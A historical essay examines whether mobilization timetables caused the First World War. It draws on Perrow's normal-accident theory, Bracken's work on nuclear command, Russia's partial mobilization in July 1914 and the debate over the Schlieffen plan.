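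Historians have become more sceptical about the cult of the offensive. 1914-1918-online's *Imagined War* (2025) says that the idea became widely accepted in the 1970s and 1980s, along with the belief that soldiers expected a short war, and that the evidence for this expectation being general is now seriously questioned. Foch himself wrote that modern national wars would absorb all of a nation's resources. But the same article notes that few officers would have denied the importance of seizing the initiative. Van Evera's argument therefore survives in a weaker form, because leaders who expected a long war could still have feared starting it several days behind, and may have overrated the value of those days.

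The war plans explain the urgency more specifically. Germany's plan depended on beating France before Russia was ready, and France's depended on a Russian attack by about the fifteenth day. With the same tracks and trains, a German army that planned to defend both frontiers would have had much less to fear from a delay of two or three days.

The railways still mattered, because no general staff could have considered defeating France and then moving the army across Germany to face Russia if the troops had to walk. This plan made a few days seem decisive, but German planners could have reduced the time pressure by preparing a different campaign.

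## Fourth view: the mobilization plans formed a tightly coupled system

A campaign that depends on a few days leaves little room for error. People who study industrial accidents have long worried about what they call tightly coupled systems, whose steps follow one another quickly, in a fixed order and with little slack, so that a disturbance spreads before anyone can stop it. On a fourth view of 1914, Europe's mobilization plans together formed such a system, and a quarrel in the Balkans spread through it much as a fault spreads through a power station.

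### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow set out the theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his study of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He summarizes it in an encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*. Four things failed at Three Mile Island. Three of them had failed before, and the fourth was a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have dealt with any one failure, but together the four produced readings that were correct yet misleading. The operators followed their training, which made things worse, and over half the core melted. Perrow thinks the whole core could have melted if someone who arrived two hours into the accident had not had a fresh idea.

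Perrow explains such accidents by two properties of the system. The first, interactive complexity, means that parts of the system can affect one another in ways its designers did not foresee and its operators cannot easily see. A chemical plant, for instance, may use waste heat from one process to warm another, so a fault in one can show up unexpectedly in the other. In a linear system such as an assembly line, by contrast, everyone knows what a stoppage will delay.

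The other property is tight coupling. In a tightly coupled system, the process cannot wait, the steps must come in one order, and only one method reaches the goal. There is little spare equipment or staff, and the only buffers are the ones its designers built in beforehand. People can improvise in a loosely coupled system such as a university, which can find another teacher when one is absent or delay a mistaken decision.

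Perrow combines the two properties in a two-by-two chart, here with one example for each cell:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dam | Nuclear power plant |
| Loose coupling | Trade school | University |

Perrow argues that systems in the top right cell will sometimes fail whatever their operators do. Nothing people build or run is perfect, so small failures keep happening. Designers add alarms and backups to catch them, but sometimes two or more failures combine in a way nobody prepared for. Complexity keeps operators from understanding the problem in time, and tight coupling lets it spread while they try. More precautions may not help, because each one adds parts that can interact. The Princeton University Press edition of *Normal Accidents* gives the example of Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped produce the meltdown. Perrow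 calls these accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, though he expects them to be rare.

Perrow also argues that a tightly coupled system needs central control, because the process is fast and only people at the top can see all of it. But a complex system needs local control, because only people close to the work can make sense of an odd combination of small failures. He doubts that any organization can have both kinds of control.

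### Who applied these ideas to 1914

Paul Bracken, a political scientist at Yale, made the comparison with 1914, which does not appear in Perrow's article. Bracken's book *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* came out in 1983, a year before Perrow's, so he was not applying Perrow's published theory, although he used some of the same vocabulary. The New York Review of Books quotes him as saying that the greatest change in nuclear forces in twenty years was their "shift from loose to tight coupling". He feared that American and Soviet warning systems might react to each other and produce "a mutually reinforcing alert", and he said precisely this had happened in Europe in 1914.

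Bracken developed the comparison in a later essay, *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*, which describes how a 46-cent computer chip failed in 1980 and produced a false warning of attack. Crews prepared about a hundred American bombers for take-off, and an airborne command post left Hawaii. Bracken thinks such isolated faults are unlikely to start a war in peacetime, because the system has so many checks. The danger grows in a crisis, when governments put their forces on alert and so remove some of the checks. Each side then detects the other's precautions, takes them for threats and raises its own alert. Leaders who had been choosing between war and peace may come to believe that they are choosing between striking first and striking second.

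According to Bracken, the armies of 1914 went through the same process. Their alerts "acted like ratchets" that could move Europe towards war but not back towards peace. He writes that "everything functioned the way it was supposed to".

One of Bracken's own examples suggests that alerts can also de-escalate. In April 1978 two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the American coast. The United States raised the alert at several bomber bases and eventually dispersed the aircraft, and the submarines soon returned to their usual positions. Bracken stresses that this happened in peacetime, so it does not refute his claim about crises. But it means a rival's alert can lead a government to back down, which is what Russia hoped for when it mobilized against Austria-Hungary.

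Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested Perrow's theory on nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Using formerly classified archives, he uncovered what Princeton University Press calls a hidden history of "close calls". His cases come from the American nuclear forces, but they are relevant to July 1914 because they concern armed forces on alert. He also argued that the organizations involved often failed to learn from their accidents because they had their own interests to protect.

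Others reached similar conclusions about 1914 without a theory of accidents. *Organizational Routines and the Causes of War* (Levy, 1986) examined the standard procedures that large organizations prepare in advance. General William Odom, who wrote the final draft of a 1980 American directive on nuclear war planning, had read a history of the First World War's origins and found it uncomfortably familiar. He told a Harvard seminar that in a crisis "you tend to do the things you are organized to do".

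### How well the theory fits

None of these writers compares July 1914 with each feature on Perrow's list. The first five rows of this table concern coupling, and the last three concern complexity.

| Feature in Perrow's theory | July 1914 | Where the fit fails |
|---|---|---|
| The process cannot wait | Bethmann expected to have to attack as soon as Russia mobilized | Armies could wait at a military cost, and Sazonov said Russia's could do so for weeks |
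| Fixed sequence | A German corps sent its units to the frontier in a set order | Governments had no set order for their decisions, and the Tsar withdrew an order he had approved |
| Only one method | Staffs could not write a new timetable in a few days | Austria-Hungary had prepared for more than one enemy |
| Little slack | The main lines were nearly full, and engines and wagons had to be in particular places | The German timetable had four spare hours a day, and the French one a twelve-hour pause |
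| Few substitutes | Troops had food, ramps and billets only along their planned routes | Later in August Germany had enough empty trains to move seven corps |
| Feedback loops | One state's alert gave its rivals a reason to go on alert | Italy stayed neutral, and Britain did not mobilize its army until 4 August |
| Indirect information | Governments had to guess at intentions from military preparations, which Russia tried to hide | German intelligence detected many of the Russian preparations |
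| Limited understanding | Soldiers and diplomats often did not know each other's plans | Bethmann and Grey both foresaw how Germany would react to a Russian mobilization |

The railways fit the description of tight coupling well. The spare hours in the timetables are only a mild exception, since Perrow expects a tightly coupled system to have buffers if they are designed in. But the railways were not very complex in his sense. A late train delayed the trains behind it, and the officers who ran the lines knew which trains those were. By these definitions, a mobilization timetable is in the same category as the dam rather than the nuclear plant.

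Any complexity came from the way the plans affected one another, and some harm came from people not knowing what others were doing. Germany intended to leave few troops in the east, so it needed Austria-Hungary to keep the Russians busy, yet Conrad's staff let most of the 2nd Army go south towards Serbia. Germany's civilian leaders also kept the declaration of war on Russia from most of their generals.

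France and Russia knew much more about each other's intentions, since their chiefs of staff met and agreed on dates. This didn't make their plans safer, because France was counting on an early Russian attack and a delay in Russia would have hurt France too. When allies share more information, their plans can become less complex but more tightly coupled.

The historian John Keegan went further and claimed that only two people fully understood how one mobilization would trigger another. *The Outbreak of World War I* quotes him as naming George Buchanan, Britain's ambassador to Russia, and Jules Cambon, France's ambassador to Germany. Both were far from home and had too little influence to make their governments listen. Their position closely resembles Perrow's dilemma, in which the people near the trouble understand it but those at the top make the decisions. But Keegan's claim is too strong,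 since Bethmann, who headed the German government, had also foreseen the effect.

### Did anyone have an accident?

The most serious objection to this view is that people gave the mobilization orders on purpose. Perrow's operators at Three Mile Island did not want to melt the core and did not know they were doing so. The Tsar, the Kaiser and the French cabinet knew they were calling up their armies, and any of them could have refused. The Tsar changed his mind about general mobilization on 29 July, and his officers obeyed him.

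Perrow would probably not have called July 1914 a normal accident. In The Montreal Review's *Normal Accidents*, he defines a normal accident as one in which "everyone tries very hard to play safe" but failures still interact and cascade. He excludes even Chernobyl and Fukushima for this reason. The governments of 1914 were not playing safe. Austria-Hungary wanted a war with Serbia, Germany encouraged it, and Russia accepted a serious risk of a much larger war.

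His category also excludes harm that a technology does in normal use. An Ohio University book review points out that he leaves out the damage from burning fossil fuels, because it happens "by design, not as an accident". Clarke and Whittlestone used the same damage to illustrate structural risk. The two ideas are therefore less similar than they seem. A normal accident starts with small failures, while Zwetsloot and Dafoe had in mind a technology that works as intended. Bracken's claim that everything functioned properly in 1914 fits structural risk better than it fits a normal accident.

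A defender of the theory can reply that the coupling was between states, not inside any one army. On this reply, the system is Europe and each government is one of its parts. The sequence of mobilizations can be an accident even though each government deliberately ordered its own, because none of them chose the whole sequence.

Perrow's article gives this reply some support. He discusses the sociologist Lee Clarke's study of a dioxin-contaminated office building in Binghamton, New York. The contamination had a simple cause, but the organizations that dealt with it fought over who was to blame, how great the risk was and who should control the clean-up, and their quarrels led to a chain of further failures. Perrow concludes that a whole "field" of organizations can have a system accident. Bracken likewise thought that American and Soviet forces had in some respects become one gigantic system.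 In *NC3 in a Multipolar Nuclear World* (2019), he extends the idea to the nuclear command systems of at least eighteen countries.

The reply is right about where the coupling was, but its tightness varied widely between pairs of states. Russia began its pre-mobilization measures a day after Austria-Hungary ordered partial mobilization, but took four days to order partial mobilization itself. Germany ordered general mobilization about two days after Russia did. Italy was allied with Germany but stayed out of the war in 1914. In the nuclear case, The New York Review of Books estimated that the plans might unfold in as little as twenty minutes. Two days is short for diplomacy, but long enough for a cabinet to meet several times and for a monarch to reverse an order.

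A single command can also carry out orders less faithfully than the comparison with a machine suggests. In October 1969 President Nixon secretly put American nuclear forces on alert. *The Madman Nuclear Alert* recounts that officers resisted some of his orders, carried out many only in part, and followed others more vigorously in ways that suited their own commands. The alert was "loosely coupled" to what the president wanted. The loose coupling did not necessarily make it safer, because a rival would have been reacting to something the president had not quite ordered.

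The reply is weaker on complexity. Perrow's accidents happen because the people involved cannot work out in time how the failures are interacting. The German chancellor had worked out the main interaction in advance and went ahead. Better instruments or training would not have freed him from a constraint he already understood. The part of Perrow's theory that applies to 1914 is therefore tight coupling between some of the states, which adds to the weak form of the timetable thesis by explaining how pressure passed from one capital to the next.

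Even this part is hard to test on a single war. Perrow complains that accident investigators find conditions A and B and blame them, without checking the plants that had A and B and no accident. Historians of July 1914 can make the same mistake by blaming the mobilization plans, since Europe also had such plans during earlier crises that ended peacefully. The theory is consistent with those crises, because it holds that catastrophes need an unlucky combination of conditions. Perrow notes that hundreds of chemical plants could have had a disaster like the one at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands, and only one did. But because the theory is consistent with both war and peace, neither outcome gives it much support.

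### High reliability, and reliability at what

Perrow's critics think that good organizations can run dangerous systems safely. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, studied flight operations on aircraft carriers, where crews do complex and hazardous work under severe time pressure. High-reliability theorists attribute safety there to constant training, learning from experience and a concern for safety at every level. *High reliability organizations* (2019) explains that the engineer Nancy Leveson worries about the same features as Perrow but is more confident that better design and organization can deal with them. Sagan compared the two theories using the nuclear close calls he studied and found Perrow's more convincing. The German railways of 1914 support the critics in one way, since their staff delivered the western armies on schedule.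 But the more reliably they could deliver an army to the frontier, the more reason Germany's neighbours had to hurry. Training and a good safety culture work inside an organization whose members agree on what counts as failure. The governments of Europe did not share such an organization, and some of them wanted things that others regarded as a disaster.

Perrow's remedy for the most dangerous systems is to abandon them, shrink them or redesign them with looser coupling. Air traffic controllers loosened the coupling to some extent by introducing separation rules and narrow routes for aircraft. Odom's directive was meant to do something similar for the American nuclear plan. In his account, the plan of the early 1970s had left a president to choose between firing 70 to 80 per cent of the country's megatonnage and doing nothing, and the directive added more limited options. In 1914 the French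 cabinet loosened the coupling a little by keeping its troops ten kilometres from the border, which made a chance clash less likely. German planners had tightened it by leaving almost no gap between mobilizing the army and invading Belgium, because they wanted to take Liège within days.

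## Could Russia have mobilized against Austria-Hungary alone?

Odom's directive gave American presidents limited options that planners had worked out in advance. In July 1914 the Russian government tried to create a limited option during a crisis. It proposed to mobilize only the military districts of Kiev, Odessa, Moscow and Kazan, which would threaten Austria-Hungary but, it hoped, not Germany. The General Staff objected that this would ruin the army's plans, and on 30 July the Tsar ordered general mobilization.

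If the timetables forced the war, partial mobilization should have been impossible. Trachtenberg's account fits better if partial mobilization was a real alternative that Russia's leaders knew about and gave up. If the railways mainly changed incentives, partial mobilization should have been possible, but dangerous if Germany joined the war. If the mobilization system was tightly coupled, calling up four districts should have disrupted the rest of the army, and an order should have been hard to stop once sent.

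### The argument in St Petersburg, 24 to 28 July

Much of the evidence comes from General Dobrorolsky, the head of the mobilization section. He published his memoir in Belgrade in 1921, as an exile, and German and French translations soon followed. Frantz summarized it for German readers in *Die russische Mobilmachung 1914* and used it to blame Russia for the war. Frantz was an archivist by then, but Ulrich Trumpener's *War Premeditated?* (1976) identifies him as the officer who had dealt with Russia for German army intelligence before 1914.

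On 24 July, the day after Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia, the Russian ministers agreed in principle to mobilize the four districts if events required it. The Tsar approved this at a council in Krasnoe Selo, the army's summer camp near the capital. Most histories date the council to 25 July, though Frantz dates it to the 24th. Ministers had considered a similar plan in November 1912.

On 24 July General Nikolai Yanushkevich, who had been chief of the General Staff for only a few months, told Dobrorolsky to bring him the material for a partial mobilization. Dobrorolsky replied that the staff had not prepared a mobilization against Austria-Hungary alone, and that improvising one could be disastrous if general mobilization had to follow a few days later. He convinced Yanushkevich, who then failed to convince the court and the ministers. Sazonov, the foreign minister, kept supporting the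 partial scheme until 28 July, when Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia. He then told Yanushkevich that a general war was unavoidable and that the army should mobilize without further delay.

Meanwhile Russia had begun its pre-mobilization measures. In *Rußlands Mobilmachung für den Weltkrieg* (1919), the German General Staff published extracts from captured copies of the secret March 1913 regulation that governed them. The regulation had two stages. In the first, the army sent its units their railway schedules, appointed officers to run the stations, brought troops back from summer camps and posted a frontier guard under cover of manoeuvres. In the second, it guarded railways in the interior, armed the fortresses, moved rolling stock back from the frontier and laid mines outside the ports. It could also call up more reservists for "exercises" than the year's budget allowed. Both stages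 began on 26 July throughout European Russia, so the army was making preparations on the German frontier while its government planned to mobilize only against Austria-Hungary.

According to Tarasov (2023), in *Мобилизация как провокация?* ("Mobilization as provocation?"), the historians Bruce Menning and Anthony Heywood showed that the measures Russia decided on 24 and 25 July stopped short of mobilization, and that on those days nobody ordered units to the frontier or sent them there by train. The German General Staff called this a mobilization in disguise, but its own figures give the historians some support. From prisoners' statements, it counted 19 units that left their garrisons between 23 and 29 July, 18 on 30 July alone and 35 on 31 July. The figures are incomplete, but they suggest that the main movement began with the mobilization orders.

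### The order of 29 July and its withdrawal

On the evening of 28 July the staff prepared two orders for the Tsar, one for partial and one for general mobilization. The next morning Yanushkevich gave Dobrorolsky the general order, signed by the Tsar, which set 30 July as the first day of mobilization. It also needed three ministers' signatures, and Dobrorolsky spent most of the day collecting them.

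Frantz names the war, navy and foreign ministers. But the historian Dominic Lieven, who uses the same memoir, describes a visit to the interior minister, Nikolai Maklakov, who was praying in his office. The navy minister could hardly believe the order and said the fleet was in no condition to fight Germany. Lieven takes these scenes as signs of how hard the decision was, and concludes that diplomats could still decide Europe's fate for several days.

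At three that afternoon, Yanushkevich gave the German military attaché his word of honour that Russia had not yet called up a single man or horse. He did not mention the signed order. The attaché had many reports of reservists joining their units and concluded that Yanushkevich was trying to mislead him.

By half past nine that evening Dobrorolsky was at the telegraph office and the clerks were ready to send the order for general mobilization. Yanushkevich then telephoned to say that the Tsar had decided on partial mobilization instead. Historians usually link this decision to a telegram from the Kaiser, the Tsar's cousin. The partial order went out at about midnight. The Tsar told Yanushkevich that he took full responsibility for the change and that the soldiers had done everything they could to obtain general mobilization.

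The Tsar stopped a general mobilization against his generals' advice about twelve hours after signing the order, and they obeyed. This is good evidence against the strong form of the timetable thesis, but it does not show that he could have stopped the army once it was moving, because the clerks had not yet sent the order. The need for signatures had kept it in the capital all day.

Parts of the army had already started to act on the order. On 29 July Yanushkevich had telegraphed to Warsaw that the next day would be the first day of general mobilization and that formal notice would follow. Frantz assumes that other districts received the same message. At Grodno, General Scheidemann mobilized his corps on 30 July, probably because of this message. The Germans later learned that officials in two Polish localities, Lukow and Grodzisk, had posted the mobilization order on 29 July. At Kalisz,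 according to a report that reached Berlin, officials issued the order at midnight and then withdrew it. Officials could therefore withdraw an order even after it had reached a provincial town, though not everywhere, and German agents could see the traces.

On 30 July Yanushkevich persuaded Sazonov to put the case for general mobilization to the Tsar again. He argued that with only part of the Russian army mobilized, the Kaiser might get France to promise neutrality and then attack Russia while it was unready. By Dobrorolsky's account, Sazonov telephoned at about one o'clock to say that the Tsar had agreed, and told Yanushkevich to give his orders and then "disappear for the whole day". This advice makes sense only if Sazonov thought the Tsar might change his mind again and that Yanushkevich could still stop the order. The order went out shortly after six in the evening.

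### Why the staff objected

Russia's mobilization plan in force assumed a war against both Germany and Austria-Hungary. Sergeev (2014), in *Pre-war Military Planning (Russian Empire)*, describes it as a 1912 compromise between officers who wanted to defend and officers who wanted to attack. One variant sent most of the army against Austria-Hungary and another sent most of it against Germany, but both put troops on both fronts. Neither was a plan for fighting Austria-Hungary while leaving the forces opposite Germany at peace.

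The Warsaw district was the most awkward part of the partial mobilization. Russian Poland lay between German territory and Galicia, so troops there faced both enemies. The government left the district out to avoid alarming Germany. But Russia's frontier with northern Galicia ran through it, and Dobrorolsky warned that this whole front would be unprotected. Many units from the Moscow and Kazan districts were also due to assemble there. The staff could either send them into the district the government had left out, or write a new concentration plan to send them elsewhere.

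The call-up was also a problem. Frantz explains that the Moscow and Kazan districts, in the populous centre of Russia, contained most of the reservists whom other districts needed. Suppose a man in Moscow belonged to a regiment near Warsaw. If the partial order sent him to his regiment, Russia would strengthen its forces opposite Germany. If it left him at home, officials would have to call up his neighbourhood a second time for general mobilization. If a Moscow regiment took him to fill its own ranks, the regiment near Warsaw would be a man short. With thousands of such men, the lists for general mobilization would soon be wrong.

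Mobilizing against Austria-Hungary first could also have disrupted the trains needed for a later general mobilization. The general plan scheduled every movement from the same first day. If four districts began on that day and the rest five days later, engines and wagons that the second group needed might still be on their way back from the Austrian frontier. Only eight lines ran from the interior to the west, so the army could not easily have kept the two movements apart.

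The Russian foreign ministry passed this argument on to France. *Russian Mobilization*, apparently a passage from the memoirs of the French ambassador, Maurice Paléologue, describes him asking whether Russia could limit itself to partial mobilization for the time being. Nicholas Basily of the foreign ministry answered that a council of senior officers had just ruled this out because a partial mobilization would disrupt the plans for a general one. He said that if Russia mobilized the thirteen corps meant for use against Austria-Hungary, and Germany joined the war the next day, Russia would be unable to defend Poland or its frontier with East Prussia.

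Frantz, who thought Russia guilty, accepted that Dobrorolsky was right on military grounds. This concession carries weight because it weakened the German case by giving the Tsar a reason other than wanting war to order general mobilization. Frantz disagreed with Dobrorolsky on the politics, arguing that the Russian staff must have known Germany could respond to a general mobilization only by fighting at once.

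### Impossible, costly or unprepared?

Dobrorolsky returned to the Soviet Union in 1925 and published a new version of his recollections in 1929. Tarasov points out that in this version Dobrorolsky says the four districts could have mobilized without delay, but that having to order general mobilization afterwards might have caused a logistical disaster. Dobrorolsky also thought war with both Germany and Austria-Hungary was most likely, because they were such close allies. His objection to partial mobilization therefore rested partly on a political forecast, and an officer who expected Germany to stay out would have had much less reason to object.

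Sean McMeekin, an American historian who blames Russia for much of the war, relies heavily on Dobrorolsky. In a 2011 book he treats partial mobilization as an unrealistic plan that misled Russia's leaders, and suggests that it may have been Yanushkevich's mistake. In 2013 he goes further and calls it a diplomatic trick to show France and especially Britain that Russia had given Germany no pretext for war. He argues that partial mobilization was technically impossible without the railway junction at Warsaw, and that Russia decided on a European war when the Tsar signed the order for general mobilization.

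It is hard to accept that the Tsar had already chosen a European war and regarded partial mobilization as a trick, because he withdrew the order for general mobilization the same day and took personal responsibility for the partial one. Officials in the four districts also began carrying out the partial mobilization on the morning of 30 July, calling up every class of reservists and taking horses and vehicles. McMeekin is right that Russia never completed it, but that was because general mobilization replaced it within a day.

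In *The Sleepwalkers*, Christopher Clark treats the same testimony more carefully. He thinks the decisions of 24 and 25 July made an alternative to war hard, but not impossible, to imagine. Diplomacy could still have mattered, though France and Russia were trying to preserve peace by showing strength.

Clark and McMeekin both quote Dobrorolsky's remark about those decisions from translations. In Clark's version, the war was "already a decided thing", which sounds as if the Russian government had decided on it. Tarasov says the Russian original is impersonal and fatalistic, closer in meaning to the outcome being already determined. In context, he says, it may even mean that Germany had determined it. He also suspects that Dobrorolsky wanted to look wiser than his superiors, as the one soldier who had seen from the start that Russia could not avoid war with Germany. The remark is therefore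 weak evidence that Russia chose war on 24 July.

Russia put the technical objection to the test when it ordered general mobilization after a partial one had begun, which was exactly what Dobrorolsky had warned against. In the German General Staff's account, the first day of general mobilization, 31 July, went according to plan throughout the empire. The Russian First Army invaded East Prussia on 17 August. One day of partial mobilization evidently did not wreck the general one. But this was a mild test, because few of the concentration trains can have left by then, and German officers were poorly placed to see confusion inside Russian depots. A switch after a week could have gone much worse.

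The army also expected to solve much of the problem soon. Dobrorolsky says the staff planned to improve the procedure by the end of 1914 so that each district could mobilize by itself. The tracks and distances would have been almost the same by then, so the problem in July was mostly a lack of preparation. The districts did not yet have separate lists, schedules and reserves.

Russia could therefore have called up troops against Austria-Hungary alone, and could have used the call-up as a threat. But it had not prepared to begin a campaign against Austria-Hungary this way, and doing so would have left an important front open. If Germany had then attacked, the damage might have been severe, though nobody has shown how severe. This supports the weak form of the timetable thesis and fits the view that the railways changed incentives. It also fits tight coupling, because the harm would have come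 from links between districts. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's phrase "all-or-nothing" overstates the limits on what the Tsar could order, but it is close to how his generals saw the choice.

Russia could also have continued its pre-mobilization measures for a few more days without ordering partial or general mobilization. Waiting would have kept the general plan intact, and Germany had not yet mobilized. The generals preferred not to wait because they believed that war was coming.

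### What Berlin knew, and whether it mattered

Partial mobilization was meant to avoid provoking Germany, so its value depended on what the Germans could see and how they would react. Trumpener used German army intelligence records to reconstruct what they saw. The service sent "tension travellers", civilians who toured Russia and reported on military activity. One had made two round trips to Warsaw by 30 July. From 26 July a special board in the German General Staff assessed the reports and wrote a summary every afternoon.

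The summary of 27 July wrongly assumed that Russia had already ordered mobilization in Kiev and Odessa. Trumpener traces the mistake mainly to the German military attaché in St Petersburg but excuses it because the French attaché had told Paris the same thing. Both were experienced officers, and both had mistaken pre-mobilization measures for mobilization. The 1919 volume prints the German attaché's report but omits the error from its conclusions for that day. The table uses those conclusions, and the omission is a reason to treat them with some caution.

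| Date | Main step in Russia | What the German General Staff concluded | German military response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 July | Pre-mobilization measures begin | The situation is serious, but there is apparently no mobilization order | Prepares to flood two river valleys in the east |
| 27 July | Measures continue | Russia is taking unusual measures | Orders railway officials to guard some lines |
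| 28 July | Measures continue | It is doubtful whether Russia has ordered mobilization | None |
| 29 July | Partial mobilization ordered late in the evening | Secret preparations are far advanced | Recalls troops from training grounds and from leave |
| 30 July | General mobilization ordered in the evening | Four districts are mobilizing, and Warsaw may be next | Begins to post frontier guards and to prepare frontier fortresses |
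| 31 July | First day of general mobilization | Russia is mobilizing on the German frontier too | Warning of imminent war at 1 p.m. |

By 30 July, German intelligence could tell partial mobilization from general mobilization, though it could not follow every change of mind in St Petersburg. Russia had also officially announced the partial mobilization the evening before. When news of the general mobilization arrived, some officers in Berlin doubted it at first. The three corps commanders in East and West Prussia were not surprised, because they had been watching the frontier. One of them, General Hermann von François, had telegraphed his wife in a simple code that morning, hours before the Russian order, that the "music" was about to start. Germany gave its warning of imminent war about nineteen hours after the order went out.

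It is less clear that partial mobilization would have kept Germany out of a war. On 28 July, before Russia had mobilized anyone, Moltke (1914) argued in *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis* that it could lead to the same war as full mobilization. (The published text is dated 29 July.) If Russia mobilized against Austria-Hungary, he reasoned, Austria-Hungary would have to mobilize the rest of its army, and a clash between them would be unavoidable. Germany would then have to mobilize to support its ally, and Russia would respond by mobilizing its remaining districts.

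In a 1919 book meant to prove Russian guilt, the German General Staff also pointed out that the four districts made up two-thirds of European Russia and would form most of its reserve divisions, which could fight Germany as well as Austria-Hungary. But on 30 July 1914, when it knew the four districts were mobilizing, the General Staff took only limited precautions, and Bethmann had just urged Austria-Hungary to negotiate. Governments would still have had to choose each step Moltke described, and each would have taken time. Russia allowed less than a day to see whether partial mobilization could bring about a settlement.

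### The missing schedules

Historians could settle more of this question with Russian staff papers than by rereading the memoirs. When Luntinen studied the Russian war plans in the early 1980s, he had to work from French reports because the Soviet authorities kept the originals secret. The most useful documents would be the lists that assigned reservists from Moscow and Kazan to units in other districts, and the transport schedules for the thirteen corps. Dobrorolsky's warning was sound if whole corps in Poland depended on Moscow for their reservists, but exaggerated if only a few thousand men and a few dozen trains crossed between the two groups of districts.

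Reports from the depots for 30 and 31 July could also show how many men the partial order had sent to the wrong place before the general order arrived, and how long officers took to redirect them.

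## Did Germany have a single fixed war plan?

Russia had no separate plan for a war against Austria-Hungary alone. According to the timetable thesis, Germany had a similar problem with worse consequences, because its only plan for fighting Russia began with an attack on France through Belgium. If Germany did have another plan, or one that let the army mobilize and wait, its leaders could have called up their troops without starting a war in the west.

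Most people know Germany's war plan as the Schlieffen Plan, after Count Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the General Staff from 1891 until the end of 1905. Historians have argued since 1999 about whether such a plan ever existed. The argument is hard to settle because the General Staff burned its old deployment orders every year, and British bombs destroyed the army archive in Potsdam in April 1945. *The Schlieffen Plan* (Ehlert, Epkenhans and Gross, 2014) contains official historians' interwar summaries of the yearly deployment plans from 1893 to 1914, along with chapters by three of the main critics of the view that no such plan existed.

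### Schlieffen's memorandum

In the winter of 1905-06 Schlieffen wrote a memorandum called "War against France", which reached his successor, Moltke, in February 1906. It assumed that Germany could ignore Russia. Seven-eighths of the army would assemble between Metz and Aachen and swing through the Low Countries into northern France, passing west of Paris if necessary to get round the French left flank. The other eighth would guard Lorraine. If everything went well, the Germans would push the French army up against the Swiss border.

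After the war, several retired officers claimed that this plan would have beaten France if Moltke had not spoiled it, but they published only extracts. The historian Gerhard Ritter found drafts among Schlieffen's papers, which American forces had taken to Washington, and published them in 1956. He thought the plan was a gamble with little chance of success. In his view, earlier chiefs of staff had planned the opening deployment and left the rest to the commander, while Schlieffen wanted to fix the whole campaign in advance. Ritter put most of the blame on the politicians, who had accepted the plan without discussing its political consequences. His account was the standard one when Taylor wrote about the timetables in the 1960s, and it describes the kind of rigid plan that Taylor's argument depends on.

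### Moltke's changes and the attack on Liège

By 1914 Moltke had been in office for more than eight years and had changed the plan considerably. The historian Annika Mombauer describes the changes in her chapter of the volume by Ehlert and colleagues. Moltke expected the French to attack in Lorraine, so he put two armies with eight corps on the left of the German line. He also wrote that if the main French army came out of its fortresses further south, there was no point in marching on through Belgium, and the Germans should attack that army wherever it was.

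The change that mattered most in July 1914 was Moltke's decision not to march through the Netherlands. Schlieffen had intended to cross the south of the country, but Moltke feared an enemy blockade and wanted a neutral Netherlands as the "windpipe" that would give Germany access to the sea in a long war. Without the Dutch roads, about 600,000 men of the First and Second Armies had to enter Belgium through a gap only a few kilometres wide, between Aachen and the Dutch border. The fortress of Liège stood in their way, and the army also needed the Belgian railways. By 1910 the General Staff was planning to take Liège in a surprise attack, if possible before Germany had declared war.

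Because of this requirement, the German army had to invade a neutral country on the third day of mobilization, before most of its soldiers had boarded their trains. The other continental armies could assemble behind their own frontiers and wait. Moltke's preparations for a long war left less time for diplomacy. Mombauer concludes that the early moves into Luxembourg and Liège made a last-minute diplomatic settlement impossible.

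The German army had a slower alternative to the surprise attack on Liège, though it would have violated Dutch neutrality. Under the orders for 1913-14, the First Army was to cross Dutch territory after all if the fortress had not fallen by the twelfth day. Schlieffen had also planned for quick action before Moltke did. His orders for 1905-06 assigned five cavalry divisions to seize bridges over the Meuse and secure the railway lines from Germany.

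Germany's political leaders knew that the army planned to march through Belgium. In December 1912 Moltke told Bethmann Hollweg in writing that Germany would have to violate Belgian neutrality to attack France, and that British and probably Belgian troops would then join the fighting. The Kaiser knew that a war with Russia meant marching on Paris first. In November 1913 Moltke pressed King Albert of Belgium, who was visiting Potsdam, to let German troops through, which only made Albert more determined to resist.

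It is less certain that the civilians knew about Liège. The passages Mombauer quotes from the 1912 memorandum explain why the army had to cross Belgium, but they mention neither the fortress nor a date. A chancellor who knew only about the march could reasonably have expected more than a week between mobilization and invasion, because the fighting troops would not all reach the frontier until day thirteen. Only someone who knew about the surprise attack on Liège could tell how little time diplomats would have.

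### Zuber's case

In a 1999 article in the journal *War in History*, Terence Zuber, an American historian and former army major, concluded that "there never was a 'Schlieffen plan'". He used papers that the Soviet Union had taken from Germany in 1945 and returned to East Germany in 1988. The most important was an unfinished study of Schlieffen's planning by Wilhelm Dieckmann, an official historian who had worked in the archive before it was destroyed.

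Zuber's argument starts with the number of divisions. The memorandum used 96, but the army had only 72 in 1906, and in 1914 it sent 68 to the west. The right wing alone was supposed to have 82, more than the whole army had. Zuber calls the missing 24 "ghost divisions" and argues that the memorandum was not a war plan because Germany lacked the troops to carry it out. Schlieffen had complained for years that Germany left too many of its men untrained or unused. Zuber thinks Schlieffen wrote the memorandum to show what Germany could do with a much larger army, raised by universal conscription as in France.

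Zuber also thinks Schlieffen's memorandum would have made a very poor set of orders. Schlieffen goes through the whole operation and then, in the last quarter, starts again from the beginning. He says in one place that a French attack in Lorraine would do Germany a favour, and in another that the right wing should turn south to deal with such an attack.

According to Zuber, Schlieffen actually intended to wait for the French and Russians to attack and then strike back near the German border, using the railways to move troops quickly from one threatened place to another. His main evidence is a war game that Schlieffen ran in November and December 1905. In the game, Russia invaded East Prussia with 33 divisions on day 27. Schlieffen had 16 divisions there, brought in 22 more by train, and counterattacked on day 30. Three days later he began sending troops west, and by day 42 the Germans had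 surrounded the main French force in the Ardennes.

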